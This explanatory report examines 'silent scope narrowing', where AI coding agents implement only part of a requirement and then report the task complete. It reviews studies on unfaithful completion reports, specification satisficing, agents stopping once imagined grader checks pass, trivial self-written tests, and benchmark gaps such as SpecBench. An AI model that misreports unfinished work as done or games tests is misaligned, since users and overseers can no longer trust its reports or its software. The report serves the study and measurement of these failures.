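# Silent Scope Narrowing: When Coding Agents Implement Only the Easy Part of a Requirement

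## What silent scope narrowing is, and why passing tests can hide it

Silent scope narrowing is a failure in which an AI coding agent delivers only part of what the user asked for and does not tell them which parts are missing. The parts it delivers may work well. For example, someone who asks for a file importer can receive one that reads the common file type correctly, along with passing tests and a message that the job is finished. They may discover that other file types are missing only months later, when a customer sends one.

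A requirement is something the delivered software must do, as stated in the request or specification. Most requirements consist of several obligations, which are parts that can be checked separately, such as handling one file format, one platform or one failure condition. Some obligations are implied, meaning that the request does not mention them but most people would expect a competent engineer to meet them.

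### The agent, its tests and its closing message

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent. The program sends the model the user's request, instructions and a list of available tools. The model responds with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing a directory or running a command. The program executes the call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, sometimes hundreds of times. The turn ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another tool call. Bolin's example of such a message is "I added the architecture.md you asked for". Nothing in the basic loop compares the finished code with the request.

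That message serves as a completion report when it describes what the agent did, checked and left undone. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) explain why this report matters. Developers increasingly hand off a task and come back to the report without having followed the steps, and an agent that resumes the work in a new session also depends on records of what happened before. Developers can check the report against the work records (the log of the agent's messages, commands, edits and tool outputs), but that takes up the time they delegated the task to save. Yang and colleagues also distinguish the accuracy of a report from the success of the work, since an agent can accurately report an unfinished task or misreport a finished one.

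The other thing a user sees is the test result. A test runs the software on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected output. Supplied tests are those the agent can see or run while it works. Held-out tests check the same requirements, but the agent never sees or runs them, and evaluators use them only to judge the result. Self-tests are those the agent writes for its own code. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built on the difference between supplied and held-out tests. In its database task, the supplied tests try three query features one at a time, while the held-out tests combine them in a single query, which the specification already requires the software to support. Zhao and colleagues worry that agents now produce more code than any developer can review, which leaves the test suite as the only oversight, even though the agent is working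 to pass that same suite.

### An importer with ten obligations

Suppose a company asks an agent for a tool that imports customer records. The request states six obligations: the tool must read CSV files (plain-text tables) in the UTF-8 character encoding, read them in UTF-16, read XLSX spreadsheets, run on Linux, run on Windows, and reject duplicate customers. A competent engineer would add four more from experience of how such files and databases behave.

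| No. | Obligation | Source | Supplied test | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CSV in UTF-8 | stated | yes | yes |
| 2 | CSV in UTF-16 | stated | no | no |
| 3 | XLSX | stated | no | no |
| 4 | Line breaks inside quoted fields | implied | yes | yes |
| 5 | Empty files | implied | no | yes |
| 6 | Linux | stated | yes | yes |
| 7 | Windows | stated | no | no |
| 8 | Duplicates rejected | stated | yes | yes |
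| 9 | No duplicates when two imports run at once | implied | no | no |
| 10 | Nothing left behind by an interrupted import | implied | no | no |

The agent runs the supplied tests, all of them pass, and it reports "importer complete".

Four sets describe the situation. Let R be all the obligations, D those the agent delivered, T those the supplied tests check, and A those the completion report names as missing. Here

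R = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10}
D = {1, 4, 5, 6, 8}
T = {1, 4, 6, 8}
A = ∅

Provided the tests themselves are sound, they all pass whenever T lies within D, written T ⊆ D. The silent gap is whatever belongs to R but to neither D nor A:

R \ (D ∪ A) = {2, 3, 7, 9, 10}

The importer therefore passes 4 of 4 tests, meets 5 of 10 obligations and discloses 0 of its 5 gaps.

The tests cannot reveal the gap because the condition for passing does not include R. Each of the six obligations outside T can be met or unmet without changing the result, so 2⁶ = 64 combinations of delivered obligations would all give "4 of 4 passed". Only one of these is the complete importer. To see which obligations the tests leave out, someone first has to write R down and match it against the tests. Engineers do this with requirement traceability, the practice of recording links from each requirement to the code that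 implements it and the tests that check it.

An agent can shrink the silent gap without changing the code by reporting what it left out. If the agent had written that UTF-16, XLSX and Windows were still missing, A would be {2, 3, 7}, and the silent gap would fall to {9, 10}. The software would still meet only half its obligations, but the company would know not to roll the tool out on its Windows machines and could decide whether to wait for the rest.

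Tests pass whenever T ⊆ D, but they can also pass when this condition does not hold, because something other than the intended behaviour can satisfy a test. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, traced such a case in Django, a Python web framework. Programs often hold output in a buffer, and a call to `flush()` pushes it through. The task was to fix Django's output wrapper, where an explicit `flush()` call did not reach the underlying stream. The official test writes some text, calls `flush()`, writes again and then checks whether the underlying stream received a flush at any point. A patch by the model Qwen3-Coder added a flush to every write but left the explicit call ineffective. The flushes from the writes were enough to pass the test, and the agent claimed a fix. When Gao cleared the earlier events and then called `flush()` alone, the patch failed. It also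 broke output objects that accept writes but have no flush, which had worked until then. The obligation was therefore in T but missing from D, even though the test passed. This is one patch on one issue, so it does not show how often the problem occurs, but it does mean that even the "4 of 4" needs further checking.

### How one routine meets obligation 8 and fails obligation 9

The usual way to reject duplicates is for the importer to check whether the database already has a customer with each record's email address, and to insert the record only if it doesn't. This works every time when only one import is running.

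With two imports running, the order of events can go wrong. The documentation of Ruby on Rails, a web framework whose uniqueness check works in this way, warns developers about the following sequence, here carried over to the importer:

| Step | Import A | Import B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks for ana@example.com, finds nothing | |
| 2 | | Looks for ana@example.com, finds nothing |
| 3 | Inserts the customer | |
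| 4 | | Inserts the customer again |

Each import ran as written, but the database now holds the customer twice. This is a race condition, which means the outcome depends on which operation comes first. Ruby on Rails recommends preventing it with a unique index, a database rule that rejects a second row with the same value. The importer must then handle the resulting error, for instance by skipping the record or trying again. This isn't especially hard, but it is extra work, and it makes no visible difference to anyone who runs one import at a time.

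*Alone Together* (2017), a paper on reasoning about database transactions, describes a 2015 experiment that tested the Rails check under load. When 64 clients inserted 6,400 records spread over 1,000 keys, more than ten duplicates got past the check. The check would have been sound under serializable transactions, in which the database guarantees a result equivalent to running the operations one after another. The experiment used a weaker setting with less overhead, which does not provide that guarantee. The researchers who ran the experiment also reported that 13% of the data rules in 67 open-source Rails applications were at risk for similar reasons, so human programmers were leaving obligation 9 unmet well before coding agents arrived.

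A supplied test for obligation 8 would typically import a customer, import the same customer again and count the rows. The second import always starts after the first has finished, so the test passes every time. If 6,400 attempts under heavy load produce duplicates in the tens, a test with one pair of simultaneous imports will often pass by luck because they finish in a harmless order. A reliable test has to force the order that creates a duplicate, for example by pausing one import between its check and its insertion, so only someone who has already thought of the problem would write it.

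### Whether the obligation was stated, known and disclosed

The five missing obligations look alike in the set notation but can have very different histories, so it helps to ask three questions about each.

We can check the request to see whether an obligation was stated. The request includes UTF-16 but not cleaning up after an interrupted import. The distinction is not always clear. "Reject duplicates" makes no exception for simultaneous imports, so a strict reader could count obligation 9 as stated and consider the table above too generous to the agent.

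The evidence for whether the agent knew that the obligation was unmet is in the work records. The agent may never have considered two imports at once. It may have tried to read an XLSX file, found no suitable library on the machine and been unable to install one, which is a case of inability. Or it may have thought of the unique index and then settled for the simpler check. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) is about this last pattern, in which an agent considers an implementation that meets a requirement and later commits to one that does not, for a reason it finds acceptable. A message in which the agent considers the unique index and rejects it is good evidence that the agent knew, but the absence of such a message is much weaker evidence that it did not, since the log holds only what the model wrote out.

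Scope narrowing is silent when the agent's completion report doesn't mention the gap, whether or not the agent left it on purpose. An agent that deliberately skips XLSX but lists it as missing has narrowed the scope openly. If the agent never thought about Windows and so doesn't mention it, the narrowing is silent even though the agent didn't intend to mislead, because the user knows no more than if the agent had hidden the omission deliberately.

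The second and third answers together also determine what kind of false statement "importer complete" is. If the records show a failed UTF-16 run, they contradict the report, and the statement is an overclaim. If the agent never tried a UTF-16 file, the statement is just as false about the software, but a reader who compares the report with the records will find no failed run. Yang and colleagues count both claims that contradict the evidence and claims that go beyond it as unfaithful, and they found at least one such claim in over a third of the reports they sampled.

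### How much tests leave unchecked on real tasks

The importer example was invented to show a large gap. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026) provides a measurement for real code. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four active maintainers from three open-source Python projects to review 296 AI-written patches. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues in which automated tests decide whether a patch counts as a solution. For the main analysis, METR gave the maintainers only patches that had passed those tests, did not tell them who or what had written the patches, and asked whether they would accept each change.

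Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier. They accepted 68%. If 68% counts as a perfect score, a model whose patches are accepted 34% of the time scores 50%. On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, and maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

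Maintainers rejected some of that half for poor style or for breaking other code, so it is not the share of patches with missing obligations. Only the category that METR calls core functionality, where the patch does not resolve the issue or has bugs, comes close to an unmet obligation. The maintainers judged code and not completion reports, so the study cannot show which gaps were silent. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and METR expects better prompting to remove many of the problems. The newest of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, so the size of the difference may well have changed since.

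An earlier, much smaller exercise by METR gives more detail on what was missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large repositories without seeing the maintainers' tests, and passed those tests in 38% of runs. Reviewers manually checked 15 of the patches and found none ready to merge, although four had passed every test. Of those four, one did not implement the core function correctly, three lacked proper documentation, and all lacked adequate tests of their own. Four patches are far too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a project's conventions imply requirements that an issue may not state. An issue does not need to say "write tests and document the function" in a repository where every merged change does both.

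Researchers can also examine test suites directly rather than through patches. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks drawn from the history of real projects. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and five experienced engineers reviewed each one. They judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. A parallel review by investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks.

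One of the four main faults was low coverage, where the tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution can pass. The engineers chose it as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), and the agent-assisted review did so for 4.1% (about 30). OpenAI notes that the two reviews differed more on this category than on any other, perhaps because missing tests are harder to notice than wrong ones. The engineers saw only flagged tasks, so the true share could be higher.

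The audit also found errors in the other direction. Some tests rejected working solutions because they required implementation details that the prompt never mentioned. Others enforced requirements that the prompt left out and that nobody could reasonably have inferred. R therefore excludes any obligation that a competent engineer could not have worked out from the request and its surroundings. Such an obligation is not implied, and an agent that misses it has not narrowed the scope.

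When supplied tests leave requirements unchecked, the agent could write the missing tests itself, but so far this has helped only a little. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build software over successive stages, compared the agents' own tests with hidden ones. Agents finished 73.8% of stages with their own test passing, and 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests, barely more than the 50.4% of all stages that did. Stages passed the hidden tests more often when the agent's tests targeted every criterion in the specification than when they targeted only some (54.9% against 42.1%), but a test can target the right behaviour and still expect the wrong result.

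*Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026) measured how well agent-written tests catch faults planted in the code. Depending on the project, between 6.7% and 66.2% of the passing tests caught all the faults they should have. In one configuration, 77.9% of the weak tests ran a faulty version of the code and passed anyway because they checked too little of its output. Self-tests also have a weakness that careful writing can't fix, because they come from the same reading of the request as the code. An agent that thinks "reject duplicates" applies only within a single import will write a duplicate test with only one import.

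## Specification satisficing: settling for an implementation that misses the requirement

Specification satisficing occurs when an agent considers a compliant design and then settles for less. Ruixin Wang and Tianyi Zhang of Purdue University introduced the term in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*. It comes from "satisficing", Herbert Simon's word for choosing an option that is good enough. The agent has a reason to think its weaker design is acceptable, so it sees no gap to list in its completion report.

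### Requirements depend on premises

Wang and Zhang start from Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson's 1997 idea that a program's behaviour satisfies a requirement only under certain premises. For example, the customer importer's simple lookup rejects duplicates only if imports run one at a time. The request doesn't include this premise, so an agent that relies on it has added it.

Let S be what the task description states, and let B be the premises the agent holds when it commits to a design. B contains what the agent took from S, plus any conclusions it has drawn while working. The agent satisfices on a requirement r when three conditions hold:

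1. It considers a design a⁺ that satisfies r given S.
2. It commits to another design it has considered, a°, which does not satisfy r given S.
3. It accepts a°, meaning that a° does satisfy r given B.

Since a° satisfies the requirement under B but not under S, B must include something that doesn't follow from S. Wang and Zhang call this "the reason". For the importer, it could be "nobody will run two imports at once".

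The definition is narrower than "left out on purpose". An agent that never thinks of simultaneous imports fails condition 1. An agent that can't install an XLSX library, and knows the format is missing as a result, fails condition 3. So does an agent that knows its design falls short and hides this. But condition 1 requires only that the agent raise the better design as an option, not that it be able to build it, so a case of satisficing may still involve some inability.

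### A `refine` method that overwrites good data

Wang and Zhang's main example comes from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 tasks that each ask for a new feature in an existing code repository. The task concerns cattrs, a Python library that converts dictionaries into objects with typed fields. When some fields fail to convert, the new feature should still convert the others and return a `PartialResult` that records the successes and the failures. A `refine` method should then take new data and return a new `PartialResult`, repairing the failed fields "while preserving structured fields", meaning those that had already converted.

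The agent was mini-swe-agent, a minimal program that gives a model only a command line, running the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. It reached its design as follows:

1. It considered applying the new data only to the failed fields, which meets the requirement.
2. It saw a drawback. If the new data leaves out one of the failed fields, that field loses its original error. The agent wanted to keep the error, although the task description doesn't ask for this.
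3. It turned to merging the whole original input with the new data. This keeps the error but lets new data overwrite a field that was already correct.
4. It wrote in its reasoning that the merge was "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable", and decided to read "preserving" as meaning that the fields remain in the result.
5. It implemented the merge and failed two of the 69 evaluation tests, so the task counted as failed.

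The table shows the difference with invented values, for an object whose three fields should all be whole numbers.

| Field | Original input | New data | First design | Merge | Corrected design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1, converted | 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| b | "x", failed | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| c | "y", failed | none | failed, error lost | failed, error kept | failed, error kept |

The same model wrote the corrected design after Wang and Zhang had it reconsider. This version keeps the whole original input but applies new data only to the failed fields, and it passes all 69 tests. The agent had therefore given up a stated requirement to satisfy an unstated preference, when it could have satisfied both. If a developer used the merged version to repair field b and also passed a value for field a, the new value would replace the good one.

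### Getting agents to report the choice

Wang and Zhang's method, Satisfix, interrupts the agent just before it writes code, when it has made many of its design choices but hasn't built anything on them. The agent receives a message, supposedly from the task's maintainers, saying that they may revise the description. They ask it to list any requirements it has concluded could be handled differently from what the task states, with its choice and reason for each. Because the agent is asked to advise on the task's wording, it can report a departure without having to regard it as a mistake. In the cattrs task, the agent replied that its merge "violates a strict reading of 'preserve structured fields'", that the requirement was ambiguous, and that merging was the simplest implementation.

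The next message retracts the pretence, with an apology, and states that the task hasn't changed. The agent must then list alternatives to every choice it reported and plan how to check each one against the task description and the repository. The last message tells the agent to carry out the plan, settle each choice and finish the work.

Wang and Zhang analysed two models' reports on all 113 DeepSWE tasks. GPT-5.6-Luna reported satisficing in 61 tasks (54%) and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 105 (93%). Wang and Zhang sorted the reasons into four types, shown here with examples from the importer.

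| Type of reason | Importer example | GPT-5.6-Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reinterpretation | "Reject duplicates" means within one file | 36 | 77 |
| Narrowed scope | Nobody will run two imports at once | 22 | 95 |
| Lowered standard | A warning about duplicates is good enough | 19 | 32 |
| Perceived conflict | XLSX support would stop the tool running on Linux | 13 | 23 |
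| Total reported choices | | 90 | 227 |

These counts probably overstate how often agents deliver a design that misses a requirement. They include cases where the agent was still undecided between a compliant design and a weaker one. Two other AI agents labelled the reports, and one author checked only the items they disagreed on. The labels describe the reports, and nobody compared them with the final code. The message also includes a request for departures, so an agent playing the adviser may produce some to be helpful.

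Without any intervention, GPT-5.6-Luna solved 47.1% of the 61 benchmark tasks in which it reported satisficing and 40.9% of the other 52. If satisficing were a leading cause of failure, one would expect a lower solve rate on the 61 tasks, unless they were easier in other respects.

### What reconsideration changed

Wang and Zhang compared Satisfix with three existing methods on DeepSWE to see whether ordinary self-review would do as well. Self-Refine has the model criticise and revise its own output over several rounds. DeCRIM splits the task description into a list of requirements and has the model check its output against each one. ProgCo has the model write a program to verify its output. The results for GPT-5.6-Luna are averages over four runs.

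| Method | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 44.25% | $0.644 |
| Self-Refine | 46.24% | $2.022 |
| DeCRIM | 44.25% | $0.645 |
| ProgCo | 46.24% | $0.809 |
| Satisfix | 50.22% | $0.897 |

The gain of about 6 percentage points is roughly twice the standard deviation between runs. Satisfix also raised the share of solved tasks from 53.32% to 57.08% with DeepSeek V4 Flash, and from 42.26% to 47.79% with Qwen3.8-27B. On the 51 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Pro, each of the five models Wang and Zhang tried solved two to six more tasks with Satisfix.

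DeCRIM's result is surprising because a checklist of requirements seems like the obvious remedy. Wang and Zhang's explanation is that the agent reviews its work using the same premise that led it to accept the weaker design, so it accepts the design again. For example, someone who believes that imports never overlap can honestly tick off "rejects duplicates".

Wang and Zhang also removed parts of Satisfix to see which mattered, running each variant once. The full method solved 56 of the 113 tasks. When they dropped the adviser role and asked the agent directly about its departures, it solved 49, the same as with no intervention. When they kept the adviser's report but dropped the reconsideration, it solved 54. The adviser role therefore seems to account for most of the improvement. They conclude that both steps contribute, but the evidence for reconsideration is a difference of two tasks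 in a single run.

The benefit varied with the reason the agent gave. On the 19 tasks where GPT-5.6-Luna reconsidered a lowered standard, 73.7% succeeded with Satisfix and 48.7% without it. The type closest to this report's subject is narrowed scope, where the agent assumes that some situations covered by a requirement will not arise. For this type, success rose only from 40.8% to 42.1% with GPT-5.6-Luna and from 53.4% to 55.2% with DeepSeek V4 Flash. The agents reconsidered nearly every choice they had reported, so a lack of attention can't explain the small effect. They may have kept the narrow scope, or widened it and made other errors. On tasks where DeepSeek V4 Flash reconsidered three or more choices, success fell from 54.2% without Satisfix to 44.4% with it, perhaps because the agent had to rethink too much of its plan at once.

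### Inability when requirements accumulate

An agent may also fall short because it can't satisfy every requirement at once. To test this, *Constraint decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026) kept the requested behaviour fixed and added requirements about how to build it. In every task, the agent had to build the same server for a blogging site, with 19 operations, and its work was tested with the same 291 checks. At the lowest level, the agent only had to use a particular web framework. At the highest, it also had to divide the code into prescribed layers, use a particular database, and access it through a particular library.

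Eight combinations of model and agent program passed more than half the checks at the lowest level, but their pass rates fell by an average of 30 percentage points by the highest level. MiniMax-M2.5 in the OpenHands agent program fell the least, from 95.6% to 78.6%, while Qwen3-Coder-Next in the same program fell from 73.0% to 27.6%. The requirement to use a given database lowered pass rates the most, by 19.3 points for PostgreSQL and 14.3 for SQLite. GPT-5.2 did better at the highest level than at the one below it, but every combination did worse at the highest level than at the lowest.

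Several details suggest that the agents were unable to meet the requirements rather than choosing to settle for less. They wrote about twice as much text per run at the highest level as at the lowest, so they weren't saving effort. They also rarely ignored the added requirements. In the failed runs that Dente and colleagues classified for two models, about 71% had logic errors, where the server ran but behaved incorrectly. Between 3.6% and 9.3% were incomplete implementations, and at most 1% broke a structural requirement. Half of MiniMax-M2.5's logic errors came from one quirk of the Fastify framework, which rejects certain requests that have no content. This looks like a gap in the model's knowledge of Fastify.

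However, the classification can't rule out satisficing. The model that sorted the failures had access only to the last 20 steps of each run, the test results and the server logs. In the cattrs task, the agent made its decision before writing any code, and the resulting merge would have counted as a logic error under this classification too. The experiment also gave agents less room to reinterpret requirements, because a formal specification defined each operation's inputs and outputs. *Constraint decay* is therefore good evidence that adding requirements can break an agent's work without any sign of a deliberate trade-off, at least for models available by early 2026. It doesn't show how many failures on vaguer tasks have the same cause.

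Evidence from DeepSWE suggests that many of its failures have less to do with ability than it might seem. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) found that the median failed run by Kimi K2.7 Code still passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. Among the failed runs they read closely, dropped requirements were one of four recurring faults, along with tests that covered only what the code already handled, damage to existing behaviour, and reliance on unchecked assumptions.

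Mehta and colleagues then trained the model on 1,700 other programming tasks with hidden tests. Its reward was the share of requested checks it passed, so passing 3 of 12 earned 0.25, but breaking any tested existing behaviour reduced the reward to zero. After training, the model solved 43.4% of DeepSWE, up from a published 31.0%, and its median run fell from 150 steps to 98. On the tasks it newly solved, it implemented the whole specification and derived its tests from the requirements. They conclude that the model already had most of the necessary knowledge and learned how to finish work.

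If the original model had just been overloaded, it would be odd for it to do more in fewer steps after training. But training may also have made it a better programmer, and the comparison can't separate skill from thoroughness. The runs they read all came from tasks where training helped, which favours their account. They also work at Surge AI, which built the training tasks.

### Obligations that never enter the plan

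Sometimes an agent misses a requirement because it never considers it. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for locating such omissions, with 163 tasks from 31 Python and Java repositories. For each task, the researchers reconstructed the requirements that the original request left implicit and a plan detailed enough for another agent to reproduce the developers' solution. One task asks for a fix to the data tool OpenRefine, which strips leading and trailing spaces from values in tab-separated files even when the user has turned trimming off. The reference requirements for this task include leaving ordinary CSV imports unchanged, which the request doesn't mention.

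An AI judge then checked how much of the reference plan appeared in each agent's work records. The figures below are averages over six models.

| Agent program | Where to change the code | How to change it | Constraints and validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 79.7% | 64.5% | 41.6% |
| Codex | 65.6% | 49.0% | 37.1% |
| OpenCode | 43.8% | 31.1% | 24.8% |

All three programs found the right place to make the change more often than they worked out which boundaries it had to respect and how to check it. Edge cases and compatibility requirements would appear among those boundaries and checks. An agent that never identifies one of these can't satisfice on it, because it hasn't considered a design that would handle it.

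Plan coverage is an imperfect measure of planning because it includes things the agent thought of late. The judge looked at the agent's whole run, not a written plan. Coverage also doesn't track success very closely. OpenCode has the lowest coverage in every column, yet it solved 33.0% of tasks, slightly more than Claude Code's 32.8%. OpenCode may have written down less of its reasoning, or it may have met constraints by following patterns in the existing code.

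Zhou and colleagues also had the judge assign each failed run to the earliest stage at which it went wrong. Misunderstood or missed requirements accounted for 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs, depending on the agent program and model, and were the largest category of failure for most combinations. The rule favours early stages, since a run with both a missed requirement and a coding error counts only as a requirement failure, but the results suggest that agents miss or misunderstand many requirements before they write any code.

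Results from *FeatureArc* point in the same direction. After a stage that failed the hidden tests, agents didn't notice the error in 94.9% of the stages that followed. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those, so most of the errors that survived were ones they hadn't noticed. These errors were in code from earlier stages, though, and an agent may treat its own old code differently from a design it is still choosing.

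### Stopping once an imagined check passes

*Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, an undated note by Fu, describes a pattern he saw while training and evaluating large agents. The agent would reason about which tests the evaluation was likely to run, write a couple of easy ones, and end the task as soon as they passed, leaving edge cases uncovered and the requirement unmet. This is one practitioner's observation, and he gives no counts, task list or records of his own that others could check.

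Fu distinguishes the pattern from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored. The agents he saw tried to satisfy checks they imagined a grader would run, but they didn't tamper with tests or hard-code expected answers. To show how weak a self-written test can be, he cites an example from Google DeepMind's MONA, in which an agent writes a test that an empty list should produce an empty list, then writes a function that always returns an empty list. *Building to the Test* (2026) documents agents working towards checks they can see rather than imagined ones.

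In Wang and Zhang's terms, "the tests will only cover the common case" would be a premise that doesn't follow from the task description. This would count as satisficing with a narrowed scope if the agent had also considered handling the edge cases, but not if it had stopped before thinking of them.

These accounts also suggest different remedies. If agents mainly stop too soon, making them continue should help, and Fu reports that a crude forced loop can improve results a lot. If they have accepted a weaker design, more time alone should help less. On DeepSWE, Self-Refine increased GPT-5.6-Luna's average run from 49.0 to 70.2 steps and used three times as much input text, but gained only 2 points. Satisfix gained about 6 points in 58.6 steps. For this model and benchmark, reopening particular decisions helped more than extra work. Fu's agents may differ, and he considers it unclear why they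 stop early.

### What reasoning text can show about a choice

In the cattrs example, the agent raises the compliant design in its reasoning before writing the code, comments on how the merge differs from the requirement, and then implements the merge. This rules out a simple oversight. The records also contain a stated reason, but it is much harder to establish whether that reason led to the choice.

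Researchers call a written explanation faithful when it reflects what determined the model's output. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires a faithful explanation to identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they combined to guide the decision. At different times, the cattrs agent said that it wanted to keep the error, that the requirement was ambiguous, and that the merge was the simplest implementation. Perhaps simplicity decided the matter and the agent reinterpreted "preserving" afterwards as a justification, but the text is equally consistent with the reinterpretation coming first.

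Models also leave important influences out of their stated reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites experiments in which reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time. An agent could likewise skip Windows support because it expects nobody to test for it, without writing that reason down.

An agent may sincerely give a reason that is wrong. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents generally carried out the decisions they stated but failed to draw correct conclusions from their own reasoning. Such an agent might consider both importer designs, wrongly conclude that the simple lookup also prevents duplicates between simultaneous imports, and choose it because it is shorter. This meets all three of Wang and Zhang's conditions, although the agent never meant to compromise. Their definition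 covers both knowing compromises and bad inferences, and the two may be hard to tell apart from the records.

The results also depend on how researchers read the text. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, the measured rate at which agents acted against their stated decisions changed about tenfold when the researchers replaced a simple phrase search with an explicit tag for the decision. The figures of 61 and 105 tasks also depend on judgements about free text, so another reasonable labelling scheme could change them considerably.

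Rerunning the agent can provide evidence that its records can't. To test whether an agent could have prevented duplicates between simultaneous imports, a researcher could run it several times with a reminder that imports may overlap and several times without one. If the agent adds the unique index in most of the reminded runs and few of the others, inability is a poor explanation for the omission. The comparison wouldn't show whether the agent thought of the index in the original run and left it out.

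## SpecBench: features that work alone and fail together

An agent's reasoning text often doesn't make clear why a requirement went unmet, but anyone can run the finished program and see what it fails to do. SpecBench (Zhao et al.) does this by comparing results on supplied tests of single features with results on held-out tests that combine those features.

In each of the 30 tasks, the agent gets a written specification and must build a complete system from scratch. The systems are familiar kinds of software, such as a spreadsheet engine, a version control system or an emulator for an old games console. Zhao and colleagues measure a task's length by the size of its reference implementation, which ranges from 1,500 to 110,000 lines of code.

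| Task | Reference size (lines) | Supplied tests | Held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON parser | 1,500 | 45 | 178 |
| SQL database | 30,000 | 15 | 11 |
| C compiler | 50,000 | 46 | 299 |
| Operating system kernel | 110,000 | 36 | 38 |

The agents were Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source OpenCode with various other models. A search program called the agent repeatedly on each task, ran the supplied tests on each version the agent wrote, and used the scores to choose which version to develop further. A single call could last ten minutes, or twenty on the compiler tasks, and a full search usually took two to four hours. Zhao and colleagues report about 2,000 runs. Newer models have come out since, so the results describe agents of early 2026.

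### The gap between the two pass rates

Let V be the percentage of supplied tests that a program passes and H the percentage of held-out tests. The gap is

G = V − H

One SQL database passed all of its supplied tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, a gap of 65 percentage points.

A small gap doesn't necessarily mean that a program is good. A program that passes 90% of the supplied tests and 80% of the held-out tests has a gap of 10 points, while a program that fails every test has a gap of zero. On the C compiler task, some of the programs with no gap didn't work. G measures how far the supplied tests overstate a program's quality, but we need H to know how good the program is.

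The comparison is fair only if the specification already asks for everything in the held-out tests. Zhao and colleagues designed these tests to add no new requirements, and for the database this seems right, since someone who reads that it can join tables and group rows will expect to do both in one query. This is less clear for the C compiler, where 61 of the 299 held-out tests check that it rejects invalid programs. A competent engineer would expect a C compiler to do this, but it is a separate requirement, not a combination of the arithmetic, pointers and functions that the supplied tests cover. Some of the gap on this task may therefore come from failing to reject invalid programs rather than from failing to combine features.

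Tests that demand something the specification never mentions can greatly distort scores. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, searched coding benchmarks for tests that depend on such details, such as a constant's name or a file's location. In SWE-Milestone, 25 of the 98 graded tasks had a test that relied on a name or path the agent could not infer. Parts of the software with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, against 48.4% for comparable parts without one. OpenAI found the same kind of fault in SWE-Bench Pro. However, Ding found almost no such dependencies in benchmarks whose makers had screened the tasks or written them for their tests. SpecBench is probably closer to these, because a database test can send a query and read the rows that come back, which leaves the agent few hidden names to guess.

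The database's small number of held-out tests is a bigger concern. With only 11, each test changes the pass rate by about 9 percentage points, and a pass rate of 35% corresponds to roughly four passes. If the 11 tests were a random sample of all combined queries, four passes would be compatible with a true success rate from about 11% to 69%. Zhao and colleagues also caution that no finite set of tests can certify that a program meets its whole specification, so even a gap of zero with a high H wouldn't prove the program correct.

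### Why the combined query fails

SQL is the standard language for querying databases, and an SQL query consists of clauses. SELECT chooses which columns to show, JOIN matches rows from two tables, GROUP BY gathers rows that share a value, and HAVING keeps only the groups that meet a condition. Suppose a company has two tables:

| employees.name | employees.department_id |
|---|---|
| Ana | 1 |
| Ben | 1 |
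| Chloe | 2 |

| departments.id | departments.name |
|---|---|
| 1 | Sales |
| 2 | Legal |

The following query asks for every department with more than one employee:

```sql
SELECT departments.name, COUNT(*)
FROM employees
JOIN departments ON employees.department_id = departments.id
GROUP BY departments.name
HAVING COUNT(*) > 1
```

A working database would answer it like this:

1. JOIN pairs each employee with a department, which gives three rows: Ana and Sales, Ben and Sales, Chloe and Legal.
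2. GROUP BY gathers these rows by department name, so Sales has two rows and Legal has one.
3. HAVING checks the size of each group and drops Legal.
4. SELECT returns "Sales, 2".

Each step needs information from the one before. GROUP BY needs to account for the column added to the rows from the `departments` table, and HAVING needs the size of each group. A database can pass this information along by having every clause use one shared description of the current rows, which records their columns, each column's source table and any totals so far.

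Zhao and colleagues found that agents often wrote a separate handler for each clause, with no such shared description. In the database with the 65-point gap, the GROUP BY handler couldn't find columns that a join had added. It still passed its supplied test because that test didn't involve a join. The other handlers passed their tests for similar reasons.

With a handler like this, the query above would fail at step 2, because the `employees` table has no column called `departments.name`. It would be worse if the handler ignored the table name and grouped by the first `name` column it found. Each employee would then be in a separate group, HAVING would drop all three groups, and the user would get an empty result with no error message, as if no department had more than one employee.

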